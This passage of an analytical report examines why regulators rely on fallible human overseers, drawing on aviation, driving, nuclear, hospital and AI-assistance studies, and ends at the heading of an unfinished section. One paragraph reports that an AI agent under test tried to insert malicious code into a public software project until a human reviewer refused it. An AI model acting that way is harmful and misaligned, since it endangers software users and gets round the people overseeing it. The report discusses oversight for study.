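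NHTSA has been more ambitious about cars with no human driver. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the agency plans to define the skills a self-driving car must have and to set tests that measure them. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective standards so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. NHTSA also proposes to remove requirements that make sense only for human drivers, such as manual brake pedals in driverless cars. Popa (2026), in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*, contrasts this with the EU's decision to require a camera that watches the driver.

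NHTSA wants to test how well software drives when it is the driver, but no federal standard tests how well the software and a person work together when the person supervises it. This difference supports the claim that regulators prefer to set measurable limits for machines. It may be partly because NHTSA regulates vehicles while the states license drivers, but driver-monitoring equipment is part of the vehicle.

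NHTSA does not always hold machines to strict limits either. In 2024 it issued a rule requiring much better automatic emergency braking, which must work at up to 90 miles an hour when there is a vehicle ahead. The NTSB says the rule covers the circumstances of both Ford crashes, so a car that met it might have braked when its driver didn't. Carmakers had until September 2029 to comply, but in November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. Morrison explained that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). If the delay goes ahead, carmakers will have two more years to sell Level 2 cars that depend on the driver to notice a stationary vehicle.

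## Why does diligence look like the remedy?

Rule makers rely on diligence even when they know about human limits. The FAA published a figure of 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see and avoid another aircraft, NHTSA published limits on how long a driver should look away from the road, and the EU named automation bias in a law. All three still relied on someone to pay attention. Hospitals do the same, and they record what they recommend after serious accidents, so researchers can count how often they choose each remedy.

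### What hospitals recommend after an accident

In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) analysed 300 investigations from 2022 and 2023 of very serious incidents in Australian public health services. They rated the strength of each recommendation by how little it relied on people changing their behaviour. A strong recommendation changes the equipment or the surroundings, such as altering an electronic form so that only doctors above a certain grade can authorise changes to the criteria for an emergency call. A medium one might revise a policy, and a weak one trains staff or tells them what happened.

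Six per cent of the proposals were graded strong, 51 per cent medium and 43 per cent weak. Four in five investigations made no strong proposals. Yet nearly all the investigators said they took a "systems" approach, which looks for causes in the organisation and its equipment as well as in individuals.

Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, found a similar pattern in earlier studies from several countries. They sorted 4,579 hospital recommendations by type, including these:

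| What the hospital recommended | Number |
|---|---|
| Training | 1,257 |
| A new procedure, memo or policy | 676 |
| A change to an existing policy or guideline | 306 |
| More staff or less work | 17 |
| An engineering control that forces the safe action | 16 |
| A simpler process | 14 |

Hospitals recommended training almost 80 times as often as engineering controls. The totals are rough, since one Brazilian hospital supplied 1,326 of the recommendations and 656 were too vague to classify. The grading is also partly circular. Lea and colleagues point out that health care borrowed these rankings from other industries with little evidence of its own, and none of the studies they reviewed fully tracked whether similar incidents happened again. The counts are good evidence of what hospitals prefer, but they don't show how many patients the preference harms.

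A remedy can miss the cause of an error, as it did in Hong Kong after a patient received the wrong dose of the antibiotic gentamicin. The investigating panel identified unclear verbal communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist as one of the root causes. It recommended describing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) report in *Our first review* that the panel never explained what had been unclear, and they would have preferred a specific change to how those staff communicate.

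Investigators may choose such remedies because they overlook faults in design, or because they see the faults but cannot correct them. The Australian data don't show which. About 42 per cent of the causes that Bowditch and colleagues classified concerned tools or the organisation, while only 6 per cent of the recommendations were strong. But most of the "tools" were local protocols and job aids, and revising a faulty protocol is a natural way to fix it.

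There is some evidence for each possibility. Hospital investigators rely heavily on interviews and paperwork, which make people's actions easy to see, and often have no human factors training. Human factors experts analysing aviation incidents found 15 or 16 contributing factors per case, while the Australian hospital investigators found a median of two, though the industries differ in other ways. On the other hand, Bowditch and colleagues cite research in which investigators doubted that anyone would carry out their recommendations, and managers struggled to endorse changes they could not pay for. A hospital can also arrange training quickly, whereas it can't redesign an infusion pump made by another company.

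For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 22 accident investigators from different industries in Sweden. They found many different influences that led investigators away from simply fixing the causes they had found. Lea and colleagues include cost-benefit analysis and other people's willingness to cooperate among these influences.

### How an accident looks afterwards

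Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. After an accident, it can make the warning signs look obvious and the person who missed them look careless, so that more care seems to be the remedy.

The classic experiments are in Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read a short account of an unfamiliar event and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some read only the account, while others also read that a particular outcome, not necessarily the true one, had occurred. One account described a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who read only the account gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning, on average, while those who also read that the British had won gave them 57 per cent.

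In all 24 comparisons of this kind, students who read that an outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won thought it more relevant that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than students who read that the Gurkhas had won did. Something similar could happen to an investigator who knows which of a hundred alarms mattered.

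In another experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still overestimated what they would have known. So an investigator who has heard of hindsight bias may still have it.

Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success involved 890 people and found a fairly large effect, about 0.6 of a standard deviation. Both failures also looked at symptoms of depression, and they may be two reports of the same study. A related finding has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated a 1988 experiment with 692 people instead of the original 20, and again found that people rate the same decision worse when it turns out badly.

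None of these experiments involved accident investigators or regulators. Hindsight also doesn't by itself favour blaming the operator, because it should make a designer's mistakes look obvious too. After the collision over the Potomac, a 75-foot gap between a helicopter route and a landing path looks as reckless as a pilot's error. Hindsight can explain why people choose diligence only if something else first directs their attention to the operator.

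One possible reason is that investigators often stop looking for causes when they reach the operator. Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, argues that the stopping point depends on a pragmatic rule and not on the facts alone. The operator is a convenient place to stop because the operator's action was often the last one before the harm, it may have broken a written procedure, and more training is an easy remedy to propose. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes the same pattern in aviation, industry, transport and medicine, where investigators tend to stop at the people working closest to the accident.

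Rasmussen observed that industries responded to findings of human error with training and safety campaigns, but also with better design of work. Such a finding makes it easier to call for diligence, but an investigator can still recommend a redesign, as Chapanis did with the wheel and flap controls.

Rule makers may also have too much confidence in their own attention. People can miss their own lapses, so someone who drives home every night without incident has little direct evidence of a problem. In the sleep experiment that preceded the American limits on pilots' hours, tired volunteers misjudged how impaired they were. But the finding was about fatigue, so applying it to the people who write oversight rules is speculation.

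### When a person and a machine both fail

People might still blame machines enough to demand better ones. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* by asking people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Some cars had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, either of whom could be a person or a machine. Others had only one driver, for comparison.

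In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Only the second driver had made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a person or a machine. In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both had made a mistake. In these cases, participants blamed the machine less if it shared control with a person.

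In the second experiment, participants gave a fully autonomous car and its maker an average rating of 75.6 for blame and causal responsibility. When the car made the same mistake with a person supervising it, their rating fell to 59.5, while the supervisor received about 70. Participants had rated people and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the difference.

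A company that adds an overseer to an unreliable system could therefore expect less blame when the system fails, even if the overseer prevents very few failures. Awad and colleagues worry that American juries would under-react to faults in cars with shared control, and suggest that federal rules may need to correct for this. Their suggestion assumes regulators are less prone to the effect than jurors, which the experiments didn't test. The effect disappeared in a third experiment, where drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

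The supervisor may become what Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure that the operator had limited power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The pilots' controls were not linked, so when one pushed forward and the other pulled back, neither could feel what the other was doing. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. French investigators listed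 the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes.

Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If it disconnects as designed and the pilot then crashes, only the pilot has failed by that test, because no certificate covers how the two work together. However, the guidance Elish cites is for small aeroplanes, not airliners like the one that crashed. The assessment of the 737 MAX, which assumed that pilots would respond at once, is a better example of this weakness in the rules.

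Three Mile Island, another of Elish's cases, is a harder test of the idea. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline, and that explanation lasted for decades. But the NRC still redesigned control rooms and rewrote procedures, so a regulator can change the machine even when the public treats its operators as a crumple zone.

Not every accident with a human operator follows this pattern. In the mid-1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests two reasons. First, the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Second, the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, so they had no obvious chance to prevent the harm.

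A stop button seems to give an overseer a chance to intervene, so people may blame overseers who could never have recognised the fault in time. According to MIT Technology Review, Elish would like regulators to ask whether the job they give a safety driver is reasonable.

Elish chose prominent accidents and relied largely on American news coverage, so the cases show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. They also concern public blame, and Elish leaves legal liability aside.

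### What the law expects of the person in charge

The test for negligence is whether someone took the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same position, so it assumes that the person could have acted differently. This usually seems true of a single lapse of attention. The driver in San Antonio could have skipped any one of his glances at the console and kept his eyes on the road.

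But an overseer who can avoid any particular lapse can't necessarily avoid every lapse. Suppose an overseer has a 99 per cent chance of catching each fault, independently of the others. The chance of catching all of the next 500 is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent. A court will see only the fault that got through and may reasonably ask why the overseer missed it. A rule maker should expect about five misses in 500 and decide what happens after each one. Rule makers who think like courts will blame individual overseers for misses that were to be expected.

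*Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015), a history of automation in aviation, finds that responsibility stayed with people even as machines did more of the flying. American rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft. Courts have blamed pilots both for failing to use the autopilot and for using it badly. After a small aeroplane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet airliner, a court faulted the pilot for leaving the autopilot off.

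In a 1962 case about a passenger aircraft that hit a mountain, the plaintiff argued that the crew had accidentally turned off the autopilot because one of its switches had no guard. The manufacturer won, and Elish and Hwang attribute this to its manual, which had warned that someone could operate a badly placed switch by accident. If a manufacturer can meet its legal duty with a warning in a manual, it has less reason to pay for a guard.

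Other cases went against the companies. When a malfunctioning autopilot threw an aircraft into a sudden manoeuvre and injured a passenger, a California appeal court required the airline to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. In another case, a manufacturer lost because there was enough evidence that its autopilot had malfunctioned. Such evidence is rare because a crash usually destroys it. Aviation law experts told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs very rarely win against autopilot manufacturers. That could mean the law protects manufacturers, or that autopilots rarely cause crashes.

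The lawsuits show how courts divide responsibility after an accident, but not whether that division leads regulators to choose instructions over redesign. If it does, a change in the law should change the design, and Britain's immunity for people in self-driving cars may eventually test this.

### Powers, units and money

Sometimes an agency cannot change the part of the system that needs changing. NHTSA regulates vehicles while the states license drivers, so no single body is responsible for how well drivers and vehicles work together. The EU's AI Act similarly divides duties between a system's provider and its deployer. Each can meet its own duties and leave the other to handle how people and the system work together. Hospital investigators also face this limit, since they can change staff training but not the design of a device.

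Divided powers make it easier for a regulator to leave a human limit to someone else, but they don't seem to be the main problem, since agencies that govern both people and machines don't always do better. The NRC licenses reactors and their operators, and it did set times and tests for operators' actions. But the FAA, which certifies aircraft and licenses pilots, kept relying on see-and-avoid. Regulators with narrower powers can also account for human limits. Those behind UN Regulation 157 write rules for vehicles, and they made the car responsible for stopping safely when its driver doesn't take over.

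Rules may also discount the limits of attention because those limits are hard to measure. Engineers can test a wing's strength and state its limit in standard units, but attention has no comparable unit, and a person who passes a test on Monday morning may fail it on Thursday night. NHTSA's 2020 letter on Level 2 cars is direct evidence that the lack of a workable test can affect a regulator's decision, though the test in question concerned where the car operates, not whether the driver is watching.

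But regulators also adopt figures for human performance that aren't based on good measurements. FAA guidance on small aeroplanes assumes that a pilot starts to correct an autopilot malfunction within three seconds of recognising it during climb, cruise or descent, and within one second during an approach. Elish and Hwang know of no studies that support these figures, and two aviation law experts reached the same conclusion in 1983. The nuclear industry's ten-minute rule had no written basis either, and UN Regulation 157 gives no derivation for its ten seconds. Regulators can evidently set such a figure when a design or certification process needs one.

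The FAA's three seconds also begin after the pilot has recognised the malfunction. They cover the part of the response that is easy to time and leave out how long the pilot takes to notice the malfunction, which is what vigilance affects.

*De la pantomime du contrôle humain* (Guillaud, 2026), a French article, reports the researcher Antonio Aloisi's argument that human oversight appeals to regulators because auditors can check it so easily. An auditor can tick a box to record whether a company has appointed an overseer, but showing that an AI system doesn't discriminate is much harder. If Aloisi is right, a demand for measurable rules can favour reliance on diligence, because auditors count overseers instead of the errors they catch.

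Aloisi gives the example of an airline whose algorithm oversold a flight. Staff were there to help, but they could only give the two remaining seats to the first two people on the waiting list. An auditor would have found a person at the end of the process, though that person had almost nothing to decide. This anecdote doesn't show what auditors actually accept.

Cost is the best documented of all these explanations, because regulators or people close to them gave it as a reason in writing. The FAA exempted cargo airlines from its new limits on pilots' hours after calculating that the limits would cost too much. The Australian regulator rejected white strobe lights partly because of their cost. The advisers who supported the NRC's decision not to automate more operator actions agreed that the automation wouldn't be worth the money.

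Cost alone can't explain why regulators would treat people differently from machines, since improving machines costs money too. NHTSA proposed delaying better automatic braking without claiming that drivers would become more attentive. The difference may be that regulators can respond to a human limit with an instruction instead of a solution. Telling a tired or distracted person to be careful looks like action. A wing can't respond to instructions, so a regulator who leaves a weak one alone has visibly done nothing.

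This would also explain why some machine limits get the same treatment. Ford's cruise control ignored stationary vehicles, and Ford could leave them for the driver to notice because a driver was present. On this view, having someone nearby to instruct matters more than whether the limit belongs to a person or a machine.

An instruction to be diligent also burdens some people more than others. It costs the regulator little, and the company may pay only for a training course. The overseer has to supply the attention, and the people whom the system harms suffer when that attention lapses. Neither burden appears in the company's budget unless a court or a regulator puts it there.

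### An overseer as reassurance

A human overseer can also make a controversial system acceptable. According to Green, governments that use algorithms in courts, policing or welfare want accuracy and consistency, but critics object that the algorithms make biased errors and can't respond to individual circumstances. Adding an official who can overrule the algorithm seems to answer both objections while keeping the benefits. In its proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission called human oversight, along with other measures, "strictly necessary" to reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights.

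The social psychologist Spatola (2026) makes a similar point about current American policy in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calling the logic of human review "intuitive and politically reassuring". Spatola warns that policymakers may confuse having a person present with using that person's judgement.

If the rules are mainly meant to reassure, we would expect them to focus on the overseer's presence and authority and contain little about how many errors the overseer catches. Most of the policies Green collected fit this description. Green also notes that governments often defend their use of algorithms as "evidence-based" but don't hold their oversight policies to the same standard.

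The same texts also fit a more innocent explanation. A drafter who believes that people catch most errors would also require an overseer and see no need for a test. A drafter who wants a person involved to protect dignity might not care about the error rate. Green's documents can show what a policy does for a controversial algorithm, but researchers would need drafting records or interviews to learn what its drafters wanted.

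### How the explanations fit the cases

Pairs of cases from aviation, nuclear power and driving are most useful when the two cases differ in only a few ways. For each pair, the table shows whether each explanation can account for the difference in how regulators treated the two cases.

| Explanation | See-and-avoid against pilot fatigue | Reactors against Level 2 cars | Direct evidence about regulators |
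|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight and blame | No, pilots made visible mistakes in both | No, the press blamed reactor operators too | None, the experiments used students and the public |
| Legal responsibility | No, the pilot in command answers for both | Partly, the NRC makes the company prove that its crews can cope | The rules themselves, but not the reasons behind them |
| Divided powers | No, the FAA governs pilots and aircraft | Yes | NHTSA's powers are clear, but their effect on its choices is not |
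| Lack of a measure | Partly, hours are easier to check than lookout | Partly, an alarm gives operators a starting time | NHTSA's letter of 2020 |
| Cost | Partly | Unclear | Written cost calculations and reasons |
| Reassurance | Little bearing | Unclear | Policy texts, but no evidence of motives |

The comparison within aviation is cleaner because both cases involve the same agency, profession and law. Blame, legal responsibility and divided powers can't explain why the FAA limited pilots' hours but kept relying on their eyesight. At most, they explain why diligence was the starting point in both cases.

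Some of the difference exists because duty hours leave a record and looking out of the window doesn't. But the FAA could have enforced its existing separation distances without measuring pilots' attention.

Passenger and cargo pilots are an even closer comparison, because they have the same human limit, measured the same way, and the same regulator. The exemption for cargo airlines is therefore the best evidence that cost alone can decide whether a rule accounts for that limit. But cost doesn't fully explain the difference, since the passenger rule also failed the FAA's main cost test and went ahead because Congress had ordered it.

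Reactors and cars differ in so many ways that almost any explanation of the NRC's approach fits. A reactor has a small professional crew, could cause a catastrophe, and is run by a company that must satisfy the regulator before it changes how the plant runs. A Level 2 car has an untested member of the public at the wheel. It would be a mistake to attribute the NRC's approach to its combined powers, or to any other single difference.

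Level 2 and Level 3 cars make a better comparison, because the EU regulates both and the human limit in both is the driver's attention. Only the Level 3 rules let the driver look away, and only they require the car to cope if the driver doesn't respond. Once regulators let drivers look away, they could no longer rely on them to notice danger, so the car had to compensate. This supports the idea that regulators rely on diligence when they can still tell someone to be diligent.

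However, it doesn't show what the regulators were thinking, and evidence of that is scarcer for some influences than for others. Agencies often have to publish cost estimates, but no one has to record that an operator's mistake looked obvious in hindsight or that a named overseer would calm the critics. Cost would therefore dominate the written record even if the other influences mattered just as much.

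## When is it reasonable to rely on a fallible overseer?

Relying on a person who sometimes fails can also be a sound decision. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, used a program called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. Crootof and colleagues describe how it flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked, accused those who didn't reply, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. An audit later found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent in cases a person had reviewed.

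An error rate of 44 per cent is terrible, but the reviewers may have achieved more than the two figures suggest. Of every 100 accusations the program made alone, 93 were false and seven were true. If reviewers had started with the same 100 and kept all seven true ones, they would have had to reject 87 or 88 of the 93 false ones to bring the error rate down to 44 per cent. However, the cases they reviewed may have been stronger to begin with, in which case the reviewers achieved less. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

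### Problems that no test foresaw

People can also deal with circumstances the system's designers left out. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, a program estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse a transfusion can correct the estimate.

Accident records give little information about how often people prevent harm in this way. *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), an article from the Air Line Pilots Association, tries to estimate this for airline pilots. Observations suggest that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights. From 2007 to 2016, there were about 629,000 successful jet flights for every accident, so pilots dealt with a malfunction on about 126,000 of them. Human error plays a part in up to 80 per cent of accidents,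 according to *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report. Dividing 126,000 by 0.8 gives about 157,000 interventions for each accident involving human error.

Many malfunctions are presumably minor, so not every intervention prevents a crash. A pilots' union also has an interest in the result. These pilots were flying the aircraft, so they could notice a malfunction more easily than someone watching a screen could. But the NASA report fairly objects to judging people by accidents alone, which are a small and unrepresentative sample of what they do.

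In July 2026, an AI agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and a human reviewer refused it. AISI's *Incident Report* adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

The alternatives to a fallible overseer may be worse. Without an overseer, the system's errors go unchecked. If the regulator bans the system, the work goes back to people, who also make errors. A second machine could do the checking. In *Better together?*, a legal article on oversight and fairness, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) prefer automated checking where there is far more information than people can handle, as in monitoring an electricity network. They think human overseers suit tasks such as medical diagnosis, where automated checks may not cover everything that matters.

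### The arithmetic of a partial check

Suppose a system makes 100 serious errors a year and its overseer catches 60. A regulator who rejected this overseer for missing the other 40 would give up a large benefit.

This assumes that the system would do the same work without an overseer, which is often untrue. Ford's BlueCruise ran at speeds where it could miss a stationary car, because Ford relied on the driver to notice one. Suppose that the overseer's presence persuades a regulator to allow the system in harder cases as well, and that it now makes 300 serious errors. An overseer who still catches 60 per cent of them misses 120, which is more than the 100 the system made in the easier cases without an overseer.

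To put this generally, let *E*₀ be the number of serious errors that would happen without an overseer, *E*₁ the number the system makes in all the uses that the overseer's presence permits, and *h* the overseer's hit rate. The overseer reduces serious errors only if:

(1 − *h*) × *E*₁ < *E*₀

If the overseer catches 60 per cent of errors, the benefit disappears once the system makes 2.5 times as many errors, which here means 250 instead of 100. With 300 errors, the overseer would have to catch more than two-thirds of them to leave fewer than 100. The overseer may also catch a smaller share as the cases get harder, and at 50 per cent, 150 of the 300 errors would remain.

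*E*₀ has to include the errors that people make where there is no system. If officials used to decide the harder cases themselves and made 50 serious errors, then the total without an overseer is 150, and 120 is an improvement. But the regulator could also keep the overseer for the easier cases and leave the harder ones to the officials. That would result in 40 errors plus 50, or 90, the lowest total of the three. A vendor who compares the supervised system only with an unsupervised one leaves out this option.

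Overseers also do harm when they overturn sound outputs. Suppose that the original 100 errors occur among 10,000 outputs, and that the overseer wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the 9,900 sound ones. The overseer then spoils 99 good decisions while preventing 60 bad ones. Let *S* be the number of sound outputs, *f* the false-alarm rate, and *c* the harm from one wrongly rejected output as a fraction of the harm from one serious error. The condition becomes:

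(1 − *h*) × *E*₁ + *c* × *f* × *S* < *E*₀

If a wrong rejection only delays someone by a day, *c* might be 0.01. The total harm then equals that of about 41 serious errors, and the overseer is well worth having. If a wrong rejection is as harmful as a serious error, the total is 139, and it would be better to have no overseer.

A study of AI advice on ear disease shows how hard it can be to tell whether it is reasonable to rely on an overseer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of images, first alone and then with a recommendation from an AI. The AI disagreed with their first diagnosis 499 times, and they rejected its recommendation in 104 of those cases. In 33 of the 104 their final diagnosis was right, so rejecting the recommendation prevented an error. In the other 71 their final diagnosis was wrong, and the AI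 may have been right in any number of these, so the rejections may have caused up to 71 errors. The AI still helped the clinicians a great deal. With its advice, they corrected 384 of their own errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

### When people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much like an overseer with the power to overrule it.

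When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI alone. Two tasks from one of the studies, which used the same interface and equally accurate AI, illustrate this difference.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
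| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

In both tasks, the AI made 27 errors per 100 cases. When a person made the decision, errors rose to 31 for the hotel reviews and fell to 10 for the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, a follow-up on generative AI, in October 2026. AI agents found and read 420 papers for it, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results bear on the second comparison, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the results match those of the earlier review,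 which covered different studies and different kinds of AI. As AI improves, more tasks will probably resemble the hotel reviews, and an overseer whose only purpose is to improve average accuracy will be harder to justify.

*AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports one exception. Teams checked whether published social science could be reproduced, and those led by AI did worse than those in which AI only assisted. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of an overseer who is there to prevent disasters. An overseer who adds four trivial errors in 100 cases and stops one catastrophe lowers the average but is worth having. These experiments can't show how often that happens, since most of them count all errors alike.

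The experiments may also underestimate overseers because they give people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the first review. People typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and only 10 of the studies told them which answers were right. Where people received both the AI's explanations and the right answers, the person and the AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.3 standard deviations. Where they received explanations without the right answers, the pair fell short by 0.31. The first estimate is uncertain enough to include no benefit, and no study varied the feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. But feedback is easy to try wherever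 the right answer eventually becomes known, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment asked for it.

An overseer also adds more when their mistakes differ from the machine's. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because their errors differed and tended to cancel out. Berger and colleagues note that such gains are well documented for statistical combinations of independent judgements. A person who sees the AI's answer first may lose that independence, which supports the European Data Protection Supervisor's advice to have the overseer judge first.

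### Overseers who are there for other reasons

A rule maker might accept a few more errors to gain some other benefit. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for human overseers, which depend on attention to very different degrees.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Does the role fail if the person misses errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Correct outputs that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | Yes |
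| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Yes |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Partly, since the reasons may be wrong |
| Dignitary | Ensure that a person decides about a person | Not necessarily |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Often, since it is unfair to blame someone who could not have known |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risk | No |
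| Friction | Slow the system down | No |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | No |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Mostly no |

The dignitary role is the one most plausibly independent of how well the overseer performs. A review of Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* in the online law journal Jotwell argues that under the rule of law, anyone who dispenses justice must also be subject to the laws they apply. This condition excludes even an accurate machine but not a tired judge. Corrêa and colleagues also point to empathy, giving the example of a teacher who extends a deadline after learning that a failing student is caring for siblings. Neither the judge nor the teacher has to stay alert for a rare fault.

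AI systems have no legal personality, so naming a human overseer provides someone who can be held legally responsible. But *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people monitoring a delivery drone, treats overseers as morally responsible for a crash only if they understood why it happened and how to prevent it, and caused or contributed to it. Restricting what overseers can do may make the drone safer, but it also makes them less responsible for what happens. A rule meant to make overseers accountable therefore has to give them enough time, information and control for the blame to be fair, which they also need to catch errors.

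A fallible reviewer is more useful when people can appeal decisions. The reviewer doesn't have to notice a rare error among thousands of sound decisions, because the person it harmed has already pointed it out. Appeals can't help people who don't know about the decision, as many in Michigan didn't, or people harmed too quickly or too badly for anyone to repair the damage.

These roles can justify an overseer who catches few errors, but only if the rule requires an overseer in order to fill them. Crootof and colleagues advise policymakers to state which role they want the person to play. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires oversight in order to reduce risk, so giving the decision a human face does not justify such an overseer there. The role of protecting jobs needs particular care, because patients do not benefit from keeping doctors in the loop if those doctors injure more of them.

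### Where reliance is defensible and where it hides a risk

For an overseer who is there to catch errors, reliance is defensible when:

- the errors left at a realistic hit rate are few or mild enough to accept, or someone can reverse them in time;
- the overseer knows something that the system doesn't, or is better at judging the cases in question;
- the overseer has the time and authority to act, and learns how decisions turned out;
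- wrong rejections cost less than the errors the overseer prevents;
- any harder use that the overseer's presence permits still passes the test above, and no better safeguard is available at a reasonable cost.

The last condition is the easiest to overlook because it requires the regulator to ask what would have happened without the overseer. Reliance hides a risk when the overseer's presence is used to justify a more dangerous use or the omission of another safeguard, and nobody knows how many errors get through. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but leave the reviewer unable in practice to judge independently. It proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority they need, and whether their organisation protects them when they disagree with the system.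 Such a test would have revealed that the Polish job-centre advisers' managers discouraged changes, but it would not show how many errors a well-supported reviewer still misses.

Relying on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft can be reasonable in one place but not in another. At a remote Australian airfield, see-and-avoid supported by radio calls may well be defensible because aircraft seldom meet. Near Washington, controllers could waive the usual separation if a pilot promised to watch for other aircraft, even on a route that passed just below a landing path. The FAA was relying on the same human eyesight there to permit far more dangerous traffic.

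## How can an overseer's limits be measured in terms a regulator can use?

Few organisations know what share of errors their overseers catch. Airports estimate this for the staff who check X-ray images of baggage. The job resembles Mackworth's clock test because bombs and guns almost never turn up, but airports measure vigilance during normal work.

### Fake weapons in real bags

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the method, which many countries require.

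1. The system takes an X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb from a library and merges it with the image of a real bag.
2. The screener decides whether the bag contains anything prohibited, as with every other bag.
3. The system records the decision and shows the screener where the fake was.
4. The airport divides the fakes each screener caught by the number shown, which gives a hit rate.

At many European airports, a screener whose hit rate on fake threats falls below a set minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to the screen. The average hit rate at one airport was 88 per cent. The fakes also improve screening, because they make threats less rare and give screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get.

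The measurement depends on how realistic the fakes are. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. About 24 per cent had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26 per cent showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In all, 34 per cent had at least one of these problems. A screener who learns to look for such oddities will score well without being any better at finding real weapons. The problems affected 65 per cent of fakes among loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of fakes in bags. An airport could avoid most of them by inserting fakes only into images of bags, though screeners might then learn to pay less attention to trays.

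### Twenty minutes at the screen

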